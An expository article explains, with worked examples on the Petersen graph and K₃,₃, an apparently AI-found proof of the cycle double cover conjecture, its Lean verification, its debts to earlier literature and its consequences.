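The two solutions have different edge bits on twelve edges, all except the three with flow value 1. Hušek and Šámal show how such a bit affects the cycles. Two cycles run along an edge uv, entering through different edges at u and leaving through different edges at v. The bit determines which entering edge is connected to which leaving edge, so changing it swaps the continuations. For example, the cycle that goes from u₁ through u₂ to u₃ continues to u₄ in the first cover and to v₃ in the second.

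The two covers also give different surfaces. For a connected graph drawn without crossings on a surface so that every face is a disc, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces depends only on the surface. This number is 10 − 15 + 6 = 1 for the pentagons, whose surface is the projective plane, and 10 − 15 + 5 = 0 for the second cover. We can direct the second cover's five cycles so that the two on each edge run in opposite directions, which makes its surface a torus. The same flow therefore gives drawings of the Petersen graph without crossings on both surfaces.

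### Testing the parity argument

The parity argument says that whenever the left sides of some compatibility equations cancel, an even number of their right sides are 1. To test it, we need annihilator flows, and the *cross product* provides some for any flow. For x = x₁x₂x₃ and c = c₁c₂c₃, it is the vector x × c with the three bits

- x₂c₃ + x₃c₂,
- x₃c₁ + x₁c₃,
- x₁c₂ + x₂c₁.

This is the usual cross product from geometry without the minus signs, which make no difference modulo 2.

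For any three-bit vector c, let h(e) = f(e) × c on every edge. When c is 100, 010 or 001, h is one of the three bit swaps from the previous section. Every other c gives a sum of these swaps, so h is an annihilator flow for every c.

Let c = 1, which is the vector 001. Then f₁f₂f₃ becomes f₂f₁0, so h depends on the flow value as follows.

| Flow value | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
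| Value of h | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Only u₀u₁, u₂v₂ and u₄v₄ have flow value 1, so h is nonzero on the other 12 edges. It selects 16 of the 45 equations, one for each edge where h is 2 or 4 and two for each edge where h is 6.

At u₃, the flow values are 3, 4 and 7, and the corresponding values of h are 4, 2 and 6. The vertex parity is the dot product h(u₂u₃)·f(u₃u₄) = 100·100 = 1, and all three values of h are nonzero. At u₀, the flow values are 1, 5 and 4, and the corresponding values of h are 0, 2 and 2. The vertex parity is h(u₄u₀)·f(u₀u₁) = 010·001 = 0, and two values of h are nonzero.

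The vertex parity is 1 at exactly four vertices, u₃, v₀, v₁ and v₃. Each of these has three edges on which h is nonzero, and each of the other six has two. These counts add up to 4 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 24, twice the number of edges on which h is nonzero. The sum of the vertex parities is 4, so both sides of the parity identity are even.

We can also check individual equations with Geelen's observation that an edge contributes 1 exactly when the parities at its ends differ. This happens on six edges: u₂u₃, u₃u₄, u₀v₀, u₁v₁, v₀v₂ and v₄v₁. For example, if we use the edges u₁u₂ and u₃u₄, the right side for u₂u₃ is 2 + 4 = 6, so the edge contributes 100·110 = 1. Since an even number of edges contribute 1, the selected equations add up to 0 = 0.

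For the cross-product flows, we can see more easily that the number of vertices with parity 1 is even. The dot product (x × c)·y is 1 exactly when no plane contains all of x, y and c. The plane at a vertex consists of 000 and the three flow values there, so for nonzero c the vertex has parity 1 exactly when none of its edges has the value c. Edges with the same flow value never meet, so the edges with value c cover an even number of vertices. A cubic graph has an even number of vertices, so the number left uncovered, which are those with parity 1, is also even. In our flow, the value 1 appears on three edges, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4 vertices. Every other nonzero value appears on two edges and leaves six.

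### Annihilator flows from two solutions

There are two solutions with shift 4 at u₀, hence 16 solutions in total, and there are equally many annihilator flows. The cross products with the eight choices of c give only eight of these flows.

We can use the two covers to find the missing ones. Let s_v be the sum of the two shifts at v, one from each solution. Adding the two compatibility equations for an edge uv cancels the right sides, so s_u + s_v is either 000 or f(uv). Since the cross product of any vector with itself is 000, f(uv) × s_u equals f(uv) × s_v, and we define h(uv) as this common value. Then h is again an annihilator flow, because the cross product of f(uv) with any vector is orthogonal to f(uv), and at a vertex v with flow values x, y and z, the values of h sum to (x + y + z) × s_v = 000.

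For the two solutions above, s is 0, 0, 2, 1, 5 at u₀ to u₄ and 4, 3, 2, 6, 5 at v₀ to v₄. This gives the following flow h.

| Edges | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢuᵢ₊₁ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| uᵢvᵢ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| vᵢvᵢ₊₂ | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

No fixed c produces this flow. It is 000 on u₀u₁ and u₁u₂, where f is 1 and 2, and f(e) × c is 000 on both edges only if c = 000. Adding each of the eight cross-product flows to it gives the remaining eight annihilator flows.

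The general count applies here, although the shortcut of counting the edges with value c does not. The flow h is nonzero on ten edges. Three of them meet at each of u₃, v₂, v₃ and v₄, two at each of u₂, u₄, v₀ and v₁, and none at u₀ or u₁. The total is 12 + 8 = 20, twice the ten edges. The vertex parity is 1 at exactly the four vertices where three of these edges meet.

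## Why the argument needs vectors of at most three bits

Most of the proof works for vectors with any number of bits k. A nowhere-zero k-bit flow assigns a nonzero k-bit vector to every edge so that the vectors at each vertex sum to zero. On a cubic graph, the three vectors at a vertex still have the form x, y and x + y. We can form the pairs from a vertex shift as before, and the compatibility equations look the same. The table of dot products at a vertex stays the same, so the vertex parity λ_v is still well defined.

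The vectors must be long enough that every bridgeless graph has a flow, but short enough to guarantee that the equations have a solution.

### Two bits

One bit is never enough, because the three edges at a vertex would all have value 1 and sum to 1 instead of 0. With two bits, a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph is a 3-edge-colouring, and we saw that equal shifts then solve the equations. If, for every edge, we choose e′ and e″ with the same vector, the right side of every equation is 00, so we don't need the parity argument.

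The difficulty is finding a flow. The Four Colour Theorem is equivalent to the statement that every connected, bridgeless, planar cubic graph has a 3-edge-colouring. *Three-edge-coloring apex cubic graphs* (2026) extends this to *apex* graphs, which become planar once a suitable vertex is removed. But snarks have no two-bit flow, so the construction cannot start for them.

### The step that fails with four bits

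Let h be an annihilator flow, and suppose that λ_v = 0 at some vertex v. The three values of h at v are then orthogonal to both x and y. Half of all k-bit vectors are orthogonal to x, and half of those are also orthogonal to y, which leaves 2^(k−2) vectors, including zero.

With two bits, only 00 is left, so h is 00 on all three edges. With three bits, one nonzero vector is also left, and we saw that it appears on two of the edges or on none. In both cases h is nonzero on an even number of edges, as the parity argument requires.

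With four bits, three nonzero vectors are left. For example, if x = 1000 and y = 0100, they are 0010, 0001 and 0011. These three vectors sum to 0000, so h can take a different one on each edge and be nonzero on all three edges even though λ_v = 0. We call a vertex where this happens *exceptional*.

| Bits | Cubic graphs with a nowhere-zero flow | Nonzero vectors orthogonal to x and y | Unknown bits minus equations, for n vertices |
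|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | those with a 3-edge-colouring | 0 | n/2 |
| 3 | all bridgeless ones | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | all bridgeless ones | 3 | −n/2 |
| 5 | all bridgeless ones | 7 | −n |

The last column comes from counting the unknowns, which are kn shift bits and 3n/2 edge bits, and the 3kn/2 equations. When the vectors have four or more bits, there are more equations than unknowns. A solution may still exist, because some of the equations may follow from others.

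An exceptional vertex doesn't rule out a solution either. By the handshaking lemma, the number of vertices where h is nonzero on all three edges is even. The vertex parity is 1 at all of these except the exceptional ones, and 0 everywhere else. So the right sides of the selected equations add up to 1 exactly when the number of exceptional vertices is odd.

### A four-bit flow without a solution

The graph K₃,₃ has six vertices, and its nine edges join each of the vertices 1, 2 and 3 to each of 4, 5 and 6. The next table gives a nowhere-zero four-bit flow f on K₃,₃ and an annihilator flow h. The last column gives each edge's contribution to the right side after we take the dot product with h.

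| Edge | f | h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0110 | 0001 | 1 |
| 15 | 1010 | 0000 | 0 |
| 16 | 1100 | 0001 | 0 |
| 24 | 1011 | 0011 | 1 |
| 25 | 1111 | 0000 | 0 |
| 26 | 0100 | 0011 | 0 |
| 34 | 1101 | 0010 | 1 |
| 35 | 0101 | 0000 | 0 |
| 36 | 1000 | 0010 | 0 |

The first two bits of f form a 3-edge-colouring, so no vector is 0000. Any other 3-edge-colouring would also work, because the first two bits of h are always 0.

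To check the contribution of edge 14, we can choose 15 and 24 as the neighbouring edges. The right side is then 1010 + 1011 = 0001, and its dot product with h(14) = 0001 is 1.

At vertex 4, the parity is h(14)·f(24) = 0001·1011 = 1. At vertices 1, 2, 3 and 5, h is 0000 on at least one edge, so the parity is 0. Vertex 6 is exceptional. All three values of h there are nonzero, but they start with 00 and the values of f there end with 00, so every dot product is 0. The number of exceptional vertices is odd (one), and the selected equations add up to 0 = 1.

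We can also show directly that no suitable labels exist. Suppose they did exist. The two labels on each edge at vertex 6 differ by a vector that ends in 00, so they have the same last two bits. Any two edges that meet share a label, so all the labels at vertex 6 end in the same two bits, which we call w.

The edges 14, 24 and 34 meet 16, 26 and 36 respectively, so each of them has a label that ends in w. The other label on each ends differently, because the flow values of these three edges don't end in 00. Exactly three of the six labels at vertex 4 therefore end in w. This is a contradiction, because every label must appear there an even number of times.

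K₃,₃ does have cycle double covers, and some of its four-bit flows lead to one, such as those made by appending 00 to every vector of a two-bit flow. The argument works for any three-bit flow, but a proof with four bits would also have to show how to choose a suitable flow.

### What a solution says about even subgraphs

As before, the bits of a k-bit flow f give even subgraphs F₁ to F_k. Suppose the compatibility equations for f have a solution. An edge belongs to F₁ exactly when one of its two labels starts with 1 and the other with 0. F₁ is therefore the sum modulo 2 of all cycles in the cover whose label starts with 1. Likewise, each Fᵢ is the sum of the cycles in the same cover whose label has a 1 in bit i.

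The converse also holds. Suppose the graph has a cycle double cover such that every Fᵢ is a sum of cycles in the cover. We label each cycle with k bits, setting bit i to 1 if the sum for Fᵢ uses the cycle. The two labels on an edge e then sum to f(e), which is nonzero, so cycles that share an edge have different labels. Three cycles pass through each vertex, and each uses two of the three edges there, so every label at the vertex appears on two edges.

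We can therefore restate the main step of the proof without flows. If three even subgraphs together contain every edge of a loopless cubic graph, then the graph has a cycle double cover such that each of the three subgraphs is a sum of cycles in the cover. The same statement is false for four even subgraphs.

In the K₃,₃ example, the third bit gives the four-cycle through 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the fourth gives the four-cycle through 2, 4, 3 and 5. The argument about labels used only these two bits, so no cycle double cover of K₃,₃ yields both four-cycles as sums. This is consistent with the three-bit result because a nowhere-zero flow that includes these two bits needs at least four bits in total. The two four-cycles leave out the three edges at vertex 6, and a single even subgraph can't contain all three, so we need at least two more bits to make the flow nonzero on those edges.

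A four-bit flow on K₃,₃ has no solution exactly when none of its four bits is a sum of the others. The graph has 16 even subgraphs, and for such a flow the sums of F₁, F₂, F₃ and F₄ include all 16. A solution would then yield both four-cycles, which is impossible. If one bit is always the sum of some of the others, we can drop it, solve the equations for the remaining three, and restore the missing bit of each label by the same sum. Of the 35,700 nowhere-zero four-bit flows on K₃,₃, 15 × 14 × 12 × 8 = 20,160 have no solution.

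### A test for planarity

Hušek and Šámal proved in July 2026 that a connected bridgeless cubic graph is planar exactly when the compatibility equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero five-bit flow. If the graph has a 3-edge-colouring, checking four-bit flows is enough.

Suppose first that the graph is planar and drawn without crossings. For any even subgraph F, we can colour the faces black and white so that the colour changes across exactly the edges of F. This works because a small loop around any vertex crosses F an even number of times. F is then the sum of the boundaries of the black faces. Doing this for every bit of a flow gives each face a label, and the face boundaries form a double cover that solves the equations.

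This argument doesn't depend on the number of bits, so every flow on a planar graph has a solution. In the earlier K₄ example, the flow from the spanning trees led to the four triangles, which are the faces of a planar drawing. Hušek and Šámal get the same result from Saunders Mac Lane's 1937 theorem that a graph is planar exactly when its even subgraphs have a *basis* in which no edge occurs more than twice. A basis is a list of even subgraphs from which one can form every even subgraph as a sum in exactly one way.

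Suppose the graph is not planar. By Kuratowski's theorem of 1930, it contains a subdivision of K₃,₃ or of K₅, the graph with five vertices and an edge between every pair. Every vertex of K₅ has four edges, so a cubic graph, which has only three at each vertex, can't contain a subdivision of K₅. The graph must therefore contain a subdivision of K₃,₃.

Hušek and Šámal start with any nowhere-zero flow on the whole graph and append two bits to its value on each edge. In the notation of our example, each path that replaces an edge of K₃,₃ gets the last two bits of f on that edge, and all edges outside the subdivision get 00. The annihilator flow h is 0 in the old bits and has the same last two bits as before along the paths. The vertices that correspond to 4 and 6 are still the only ones where h is nonzero on all three edges. Their parities are 1 and 0, so the equations again add up to 0 = 1.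 The starting flow needs two bits if the graph has a 3-edge-colouring and three otherwise, so the extended flow has four or five bits.

### Four bits on the Petersen graph

Only snarks need the fifth bit in this construction. Hušek and Šámal report that their experiments suggest four bits are always enough to find a flow without a solution on a nonplanar cubic graph, but they could not prove it.

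It is true for the Petersen graph. The appended bits are nonzero on part of the K₃,₃ subdivision, so the first bits have to be nonzero only on the remaining edges. Two bits can be enough for that, even on a snark. The following four-bit flow has no solution.

| Edges | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢuᵢ₊₁ | 0010 | 0100 | 1000 | 1011 | 0110 |
| uᵢvᵢ | 0100 | 0110 | 1100 | 0011 | 1101 |
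| vᵢvᵢ₊₂ | 1000 | 1111 | 0100 | 1100 | 1001 |

The seven edges whose vectors end in 00 are u₁u₂, u₂u₃, u₂v₂, v₂v₄, v₀v₂, u₀v₀ and v₃v₀, and they form a connected subgraph. In a solution, all the labels on these edges would therefore end in the same two bits w. The three edges at u₄ lead to u₃, u₀ and v₄, each of which is an endpoint of one of the seven edges. Each edge at u₄ would therefore have exactly one label ending in w, which gives three such labels in total, again an odd number.

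### Where the proof uses the other conditions

As Kintali notes, the proof needs the graph to be bridgeless only to obtain the flow. A graph with a bridge has no nowhere-zero flow, however long the vectors are, and every bridgeless graph already has one with three-bit vectors. A fourth bit therefore would not extend the method to any new graphs.

The graph also has to be cubic. At a vertex with four edges, the parity identity can fail even with three bits. Let the edges a, b, c and d have the vectors x = 100, y = 010, z = 001 and w = 111, which sum to 000. For any shift t, we can still choose pairs with the right sums:

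- {t, t + x} on a,
- {t + x, t + x + y} on b,
- {t + x + y, t + w} on c,
- {t + w, t} on d.

Each label appears twice, so the pairs are valid at this vertex. Let h be 010 on a and c, and 000 on b and d. These values sum to 000 and are orthogonal to the flow values on their edges. Only c contributes to the right side, because its offset is x + y = 110 and 010·110 = 1, while the offset of a is 000. The vertex therefore contributes 1, although h is nonzero on two edges. Reordering the edges doesn't help, because the same thing then happens with another pair of edges that are not next to each other in the new order.

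## Whether the proof is correct, and which step is new

The proof is correct. Several groups have checked it in Lean, and the first independent write-up appeared ten days after the proof's release. The first press reports had treated it as unconfirmed. It is harder to say how much of the proof is new, because most of its ingredients date from the 1980s or earlier.

### Independent write-ups

Carmesin says on the Matroid Union, a mathematics blog, that the proof is correct, and he lists the checks that support this. Geelen and Oum each wrote out the complete proof in a different form. Krystal Guo formalised the core argument in Lean. Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin produced another Lean version, and OpenAI released a third.

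The write-ups are good evidence that the proof is correct because each one rebuilds the argument. Geelen wrote the notes "to clarify, to myself" how the proof works. Hušek and Šámal derived the same equations from drawings of graphs on surfaces and used them to prove new theorems. A mistake in OpenAI's choice of offsets or use of dual spaces would not affect these versions.

Kintali and Oum also use different older results for the reduction to cubic graphs and for the three-bit flow, so if any one of these results were wrong, there would still be another way to prove the theorem.

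### The checks in Lean

OpenAI published its Lean version alongside the proof, in the cdc-lean repository. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues describe in detail what their version assumes and how they made it. Their system, Theo, uses a team of AI agents to translate a paper into Lean. It ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the translation did not depend on the model that found the proof.

The finished Lean version contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof. Beyond Lean's own axioms, it assumes only the three classical results mentioned earlier: Fleischner's lemma, the spanning-tree theorem and Oswald Veblen's theorem that even subgraphs split into cycles. It does not assume the flow theorem or the reduction to cubic graphs, so Lean checks how both follow from these axioms, as well as the new part of the proof.

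Lean can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement in the code. As Spencer points out in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, people still have to confirm that this statement is the original conjecture. The definition of a cycle needs particular care, because if walking along an edge and back counted as a cycle, the theorem would follow at once from doubling every edge. Lean would accept that proof, even though it would not prove the conjecture. Excluding pairs of parallel edges from the definition would be a harmless mistake, because the statement would then be false for two vertices joined by two edges, and Lean would reject any attempted proof.

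Theo tests each new definition by proposing several well-known facts about it and trying to prove them. If the attempts fail, the definition may be wrong. To check a statement, the system strips the comments from the Lean code, has a model translate the code back into ordinary language, and compares the result with the original. During the proof, a separate tool rejects any attempt that alters the statement. Human experts then compared the final version with OpenAI's note.

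While formalising a paper from STOC 2025, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the system found a counterexample to one of the published lemmas, so it does not simply approve whatever it receives. It found no such error in OpenAI's proof, which was also the cheapest of the seven papers that the group formalised, costing about $438 in computing at list prices.

### Ingredients that were already known

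The first two steps of the proof were already known, and OpenAI presents them as such. The reduction to cubic graphs comes from Seymour and Jaeger, and the three-bit flow comes from Kilpatrick and Jaeger.

The idea of turning a flow into a double cover is older still. Hušek and Šámal trace it to Tutte's *On the imbedding of linear graphs in surfaces*, published in 1949, though Tutte gave the year as 1948 in a letter to Fleischner. On a cubic graph, Tutte's result links nowhere-zero two-bit flows to double covers by four even subgraphs. Both directions are special cases of the method in the new proof. Using equal shifts turns the flow into a cover, and adding the names of the two subgraphs on each edge turns the cover back into a flow.

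Several mathematicians tried to extend this link. Kintali mentions Zhang's work on 4-flows and a method by Xie and Zhang that builds a double cover from a pair of integer flows. Their method works only if the two flows meet conditions on their parity and on where they are nonzero, but OpenAI's proof works with any nowhere-zero three-bit flow.

### Seven subgraphs that cover every edge four times

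In *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles* (1983), Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger came close to a double cover by proving that every bridgeless graph has seven even subgraphs, with each edge in exactly four of them. The proof, which Oum includes, takes only a few lines given a nowhere-zero three-bit flow f.

For each three-bit vector c, let F_c be the set of edges e with c·f(e) = 1. If c is 100, 010 or 001, F_c is F₁, F₂ or F₃, the even subgraphs given by the bits of f. Every other nonzero c gives a sum of these. For example, 110·f(e) is the sum of the first two bits of f(e), so F_110 = F₁ + F₂. The seven nonzero choices of c therefore give seven even subgraphs.

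Let e be any edge, and let x = f(e). Since x is not 000, some vector p satisfies p·x = 1. We divide the eight three-bit vectors into four pairs of the form c and c + p. Since (c + p)·x = c·x + 1, exactly one vector in each pair has dot product 1 with x. This gives four vectors, none of which is 000, so e lies in exactly four of the seven subgraphs.

For the flow on K₄ that we built from three spanning trees, the seven subgraphs are as follows.

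| c | Edges in F_c | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ac, ad, bc, bd | four-cycle |
| 010 | bc, bd, cd | triangle |
| 001 | ab, ac, bc | triangle |
| 110 | ac, ad, cd | triangle |
| 101 | ab, ad, bd | triangle |
| 011 | ab, ac, bd, cd | four-cycle |
| 111 | ab, ad, bc, cd | four-cycle |

The only cycles in K₄ are its four triangles and three four-cycles, so here we can choose either set as a double cover.

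This never works on a snark. Suppose that a three-bit flow on a cubic graph does not use some nonzero vector w. Exactly three nonzero vectors c are orthogonal to w, and together with 000 they form a plane. The only nonzero vector orthogonal to the whole plane is w. Any other nonzero x therefore has dot product 1 with half of the plane's four vectors, which means with two of the three nonzero ones. The three corresponding subgraphs F_c cover every edge exactly twice, so the graph has a 3-edge-colouring. (In the K₄ example, w is 011 and the three subgraphs are the four-cycles.)

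Every nowhere-zero three-bit flow on a snark therefore uses all seven nonzero vectors. As we saw, no selection of the seven subgraphs is then a double cover, even with repeats.

Genghua Fan (1992) found ten even subgraphs that together contain every edge exactly six times, as Oum recounts. By combining copies of Fan's cover with copies of the 1983 cover, we can cover every edge any larger even number of times. So for more than thirty years, two was the only even number for which the question remained open.

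The new cover contains more information than the one from 1983. As we saw, F₁, F₂ and F₃ are sums of cycles in the new cover, and the cycles' labels show which ones to add, so the labelled cover determines all seven of the older subgraphs. But different covers can give the same seven subgraphs F_c. On the Petersen graph, a single flow led to both the six pentagons and a cover by five cycles. To get a double cover, one has to make choices that the flow does not determine and show that they can agree across the whole graph.

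### Which step is new

OpenAI calls the conversion of vectors into pairs the "key reduction". Finding suitable pairs directly is no easier than finding a double cover, because a cubic graph has such pairs exactly when it has a double cover by at most eight even subgraphs. The conversion is useful because it starts from a flow, which fixes the sum of the two labels on each edge and leaves the remaining choices as unknowns in a system of linear equations. The conversion still depends on the lemma that these equations have a solution.

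Hušek and Šámal call the right side of the equations the "key novelty", and the proof does differ from Tutte's case there. In Tutte's case, a suitable choice of neighbouring edges makes every right side zero. On a connected snark, some edge has different Fano lines at its two ends, and its right side is nonzero whichever neighbouring edges we choose. Nonzero right sides are easy to write down, but equations of the same form sometimes have no solution for four-bit flows, so the proof must also show that they always have one for three-bit flows.

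Kintali's account fits the proof best. In it, the main new result is the theorem that the vertex shifts can always be chosen so that the two ends of every edge agree. This includes both the equations and the proof that they have a solution. Most of that proof is standard. The criterion about 0 = 1 is textbook linear algebra, and counting every edge from both ends is one of the oldest arguments in graph theory. The unusual part is the identity that links them. Each vertex's contribution to the right side equals the number of its edges with nonzero h, modulo 2, so a question about linear equations becomes a count of edges.

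The Decoder quotes Thomas Bloom as saying that the proof is "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". The dates support this, since the spanning-tree theorem appeared in 1961, the flow theorem appeared in the mid-1970s, and the last step requires no later mathematics.

The proof fits less well with Bloom's suggestion that people may have tried the natural labelling and given up when the linear algebra failed. Bloom offers this only as something "one can imagine", and names nobody who tried. The simplest labelling already breaks the rule at a single vertex, before there is any linear algebra to check. Every choice of pairs that has the right sums and obeys the rule at each vertex is equivalent to OpenAI's choice, and the resulting equations always have a solution. So someone who wrote down the correct equations for a three-bit flow could not have seen them fail on any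 cubic graph. The equations can fail with longer vectors, which might have discouraged someone who began with the general case.

It seems more likely that nobody had written these equations down. Hušek and Šámal had conjectured in an earlier paper that every bridgeless cubic graph has many double covers. In July 2026 they proved their bound for graphs with a 3-edge-colouring by counting solutions of the same equations. The right-hand sides are zero in that case, so their argument doesn't need OpenAI's lemma and could have been found earlier. Both specialise in counting double covers, but they found it only after seeing the new proof, which suggests that the linear system itself was unfamiliar.

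The problem's reputation may also have played a part. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The magazine concluded that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas. That is fair if it means new theories or new kinds of mathematical object, but the theorem about three-bit flows is the new result that earlier work lacked.

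### The missing citations

According to The Decoder, Bloom traces the proof's core ideas back to at least the 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and calls it "a shame" that OpenAI's note does not mention such work. A reader of the note alone might think the AI had invented the whole strategy.

Bloom is right that OpenAI's note omits the 1983 paper from its references. The note's ten references include Kilpatrick's thesis, two papers by Jaeger, two by Seymour, and Tutte's 1954 paper on flows. The 1983 paper is not obscure, since Open Problem Garden's reference page on the problem, *Cycle double cover conjecture*, includes it in a short bibliography.

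Despite the omission, the note credits the flow to Kilpatrick and Jaeger, whose proofs are older than the 1983 paper. But it does not mention that others had already used the three bits to build covers of every bridgeless graph. The reference list also leaves out Tutte's 1949 paper, although it includes the 1987 letter in which Tutte names that paper as the closest earlier work.

The entry for that letter is curious because the letter was private. Zhang received a photocopy from Fleischner and planned to cite it in a book that came out in 2012. The reference in OpenAI's note therefore probably came from a later publication that the list leaves out. This slightly supports Bloom's broader complaint that AI-written papers use material from the literature without naming the source.

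Bloom goes further and assumes that the earlier work strongly influenced the proof, since these models usually begin by searching for related papers. That is plausible, but neither the note nor the prompt shows what the model read. Anything it found would also have lacked the step from the 1983 theorem to the new one.

### What the prompt supplied

OpenAI's two-page *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* defines graphs, bridges and cycles, including the convention that two parallel edges form a cycle, and tells the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. This instruction directed the model to look for a proof rather than a counterexample, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

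Most of the rest of the prompt concerns how to organise the search. The model could use up to 64 agents at once and had to start them on substantially different approaches. The prompt lists eleven broad types, including reductions, embeddings, structural inductions, algebraic viewpoints and "flow formulations". The model was not to tell most agents which approach looked best at the time. It also had to group the approaches by their underlying idea, and move agents elsewhere if too many pursued the same one. An approach that stalled at a lemma as hard as the conjecture counted as blocked until a new mechanism was proposed.

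Other agents had to look for errors. The prompt listed typical ones, including closed trails mistaken for cycles, bridges created by a reduction, and arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. These warnings reflect knowledge of the problem, since the reduction to cubic graphs, for instance, has to deal with the first two.

The prompt does not contain the construction, or any reference to three-bit vectors, pairs of labels or a system of equations. Cubic graphs appear only in a statement that a proof restricted to them would not be enough. The hard part of this proof is making the choices at each vertex, which are easy on their own, agree across the graph. One instruction does come close to this difficulty: the model must reject any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is routine. But many approaches to the conjecture have the same difficulty, and the instruction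 gives no hint of how to resolve it.

The model was allowed to search the web only for ordinary background and standard named theorems, not for a solution to the conjecture. So it could have looked up the flow theorem, and probably the 1983 theorem too.

Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort. The prompt required the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The model finished in under an hour, so its success did not depend on an unusually long search, though 64 agents can try many variations in that time.

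## What follows from the theorem and what stays open

The conjecture states only that a cycle double cover exists, but the proof also limits the number of even subgraphs in the cover. It uses eight labels, and the edges with any one label form an even subgraph. Every loopless bridgeless cubic graph therefore has an *8-cycle double cover*, a list of at most eight even subgraphs in which every edge appears exactly twice.

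Oum notes that eight even subgraphs are also enough to double cover every bridgeless graph. Shrinking the rings from the ring construction turns each even subgraph into an even subgraph of the original graph, and we can add each loop to any two of the eight. The number of cycles has no such bound, since one even subgraph can consist of many cycles.

### Counting the covers

As we saw, a double cover by eight named subgraphs determines a flow and a set of vertex shifts, and these give back the same cover. Hušek and Šámal state this as a one-to-one correspondence between *labelled* 8-cycle double covers and pairs of a nowhere-zero three-bit flow and a solution of its compatibility equations. In a labelled cover, each three-bit vector names one even subgraph, possibly an empty one. Counting labelled covers is therefore the same as counting solutions over all such flows.

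We can check this on K₄, which has only two cycle double covers, the four triangles and the three cycles of length four. Any two cycles in the same cover share an edge, so they need different names. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to name the triangles and 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to name the four-cycles, which makes 2,016 labelled covers. Of the 210 flows on K₄, 42 come from 3-edge-colourings and have 16 solutions each. The other 168 differ from the spanning-tree flow only by an invertible linear map, so they have 8 solutions each. This gives 42 × 16 + 168 × 8 = 2,016 solutions, the same as the number of labelled covers.

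Hušek and Šámal also interpret the equations as instructions for building a surface. We thicken each vertex into a small disc and each edge into a strip between two discs, then glue another disc, called a face, along each boundary curve. We fix a cyclic order of the edges at each vertex and let e′ and e″ be the edges that follow e at its two ends. The strip for e is then flat if ε_e = 1 and has a half-twist if ε_e = 0. The three labels at a vertex v are the labels of the three faces that meet there, and t_v + f(e) is the label of the face opposite e.

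Two labelled covers of a connected cubic graph consist of the same cycles exactly when they have the same twist bit on every edge, even if they come from different flows. K₄ has six edges and so 2⁶ = 64 choices of twists, but only two give a cycle double cover. In each of the other 62, some face runs along the same edge twice.

For connected cubic graphs with a 3-edge-colouring, counting solutions gives a lower bound on the number of covers. Such a graph with n vertices has a two-bit flow, and the flow's compatibility equations are 3n bit equations in 7n/2 unknown bits. Each nonzero two-bit vector is orthogonal to exactly one nonzero vector, the one with its bits swapped. An annihilator flow that is nonzero on one edge must therefore be nonzero on all neighbouring edges, and hence on every edge. Only one annihilator flow exists besides the zero flow, so just one equation follows from the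 others. This gives 2^(n/2+1) solutions. Adding the same two-bit vector to all the shifts doesn't change the cover, so each cover comes from four solutions. The graph therefore has at least 2^(n/2−1) different cycle double covers. The bound is exact for K₄, which has 2.

Hušek and Šámal had earlier conjectured the same bound for every connected bridgeless cubic graph. For graphs without a 3-edge-colouring, they prove a weaker result by counting flows. A theorem of DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal gives at least 2^(n/2−1) nowhere-zero three-bit flows on every 3-edge-connected cubic graph, and each flow has at least eight solutions. This gives at least 2^(n/2+2) labelled covers, but many of them may differ only in the names of their cycles. A cover with c cycles has at most a constant times 6^c namings. If the graph has *girth* (shortest cycle length) g, then c is at most 3n/g, because the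 cover contains 3n edge occurrences. For g ≥ 16, the labelled covers outnumber the namings of any one cover by a factor that grows exponentially with n, so the number of different covers also grows exponentially.

A simpler way to count flows also works, but it requires girth 28. It starts with any nowhere-zero flow and the nonzero vector z that the flow uses least often. Adding z along an even subgraph that avoids every edge with value z gives another nowhere-zero flow, and there are at least 2^(2n/7+1) such subgraphs.

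### Results that no longer need an assumption

In 1980, Adrian Bondy conjectured that every connected bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices and no parallel edges, except K₄, has a cycle double cover with at most n/2 cycles. Hong-Jian Lai, Xingxing Yu and Cun-Quan Zhang proved in 1994 that this is true of every such graph that has a cycle double cover. The theorem shows that they all have one, so Bondy's conjecture follows, as Oum points out. K₄ is an exception because the bound would allow only two cycles, which have at most eight edges in total, and a double cover needs twelve. The Petersen graph has ten vertices, so it must have a cover with at most five cycles, and the second cover we found has exactly five.

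Bondy also conjectured that every connected bridgeless graph with n vertices and no loops or parallel edges has a cycle double cover with at most n − 1 cycles. Oum notes that the new method does not immediately prove this. The complete graph on n vertices, in which an edge joins every two vertices, needs at least n − 1 cycles. Each of its vertices has n − 1 edges, which must each be covered twice, and a cycle through the vertex covers two of them once, so n − 1 cycles must pass through each vertex.

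Another consequence concerns *binary matroids*. We can represent a binary matroid by a finite list of bit vectors of the same length. A *zero-sum set* is a selection of these vectors that adds up to zero modulo 2. A cycle double cover of the matroid is a list of zero-sum sets that together contain each vector in the original list exactly twice. For a graph, we give each edge a vector with one bit per vertex, equal to 1 at the two ends of the edge and 0 elsewhere. The zero-sum sets are then the even subgraphs. The counterpart of a bridge is a *coloop*, an element that belongs to no zero-sum set.

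Some binary matroids without coloops have no cycle double cover. The smallest example in this theory is F₇\*, the dual of the Fano matroid. We can label its seven elements with the nonzero three-bit vectors so that its nonempty zero-sum sets are the sets {x : c·x = 1}, one for each nonzero c. Each set has four elements, and we saw that no selection of them contains each vector exactly twice.

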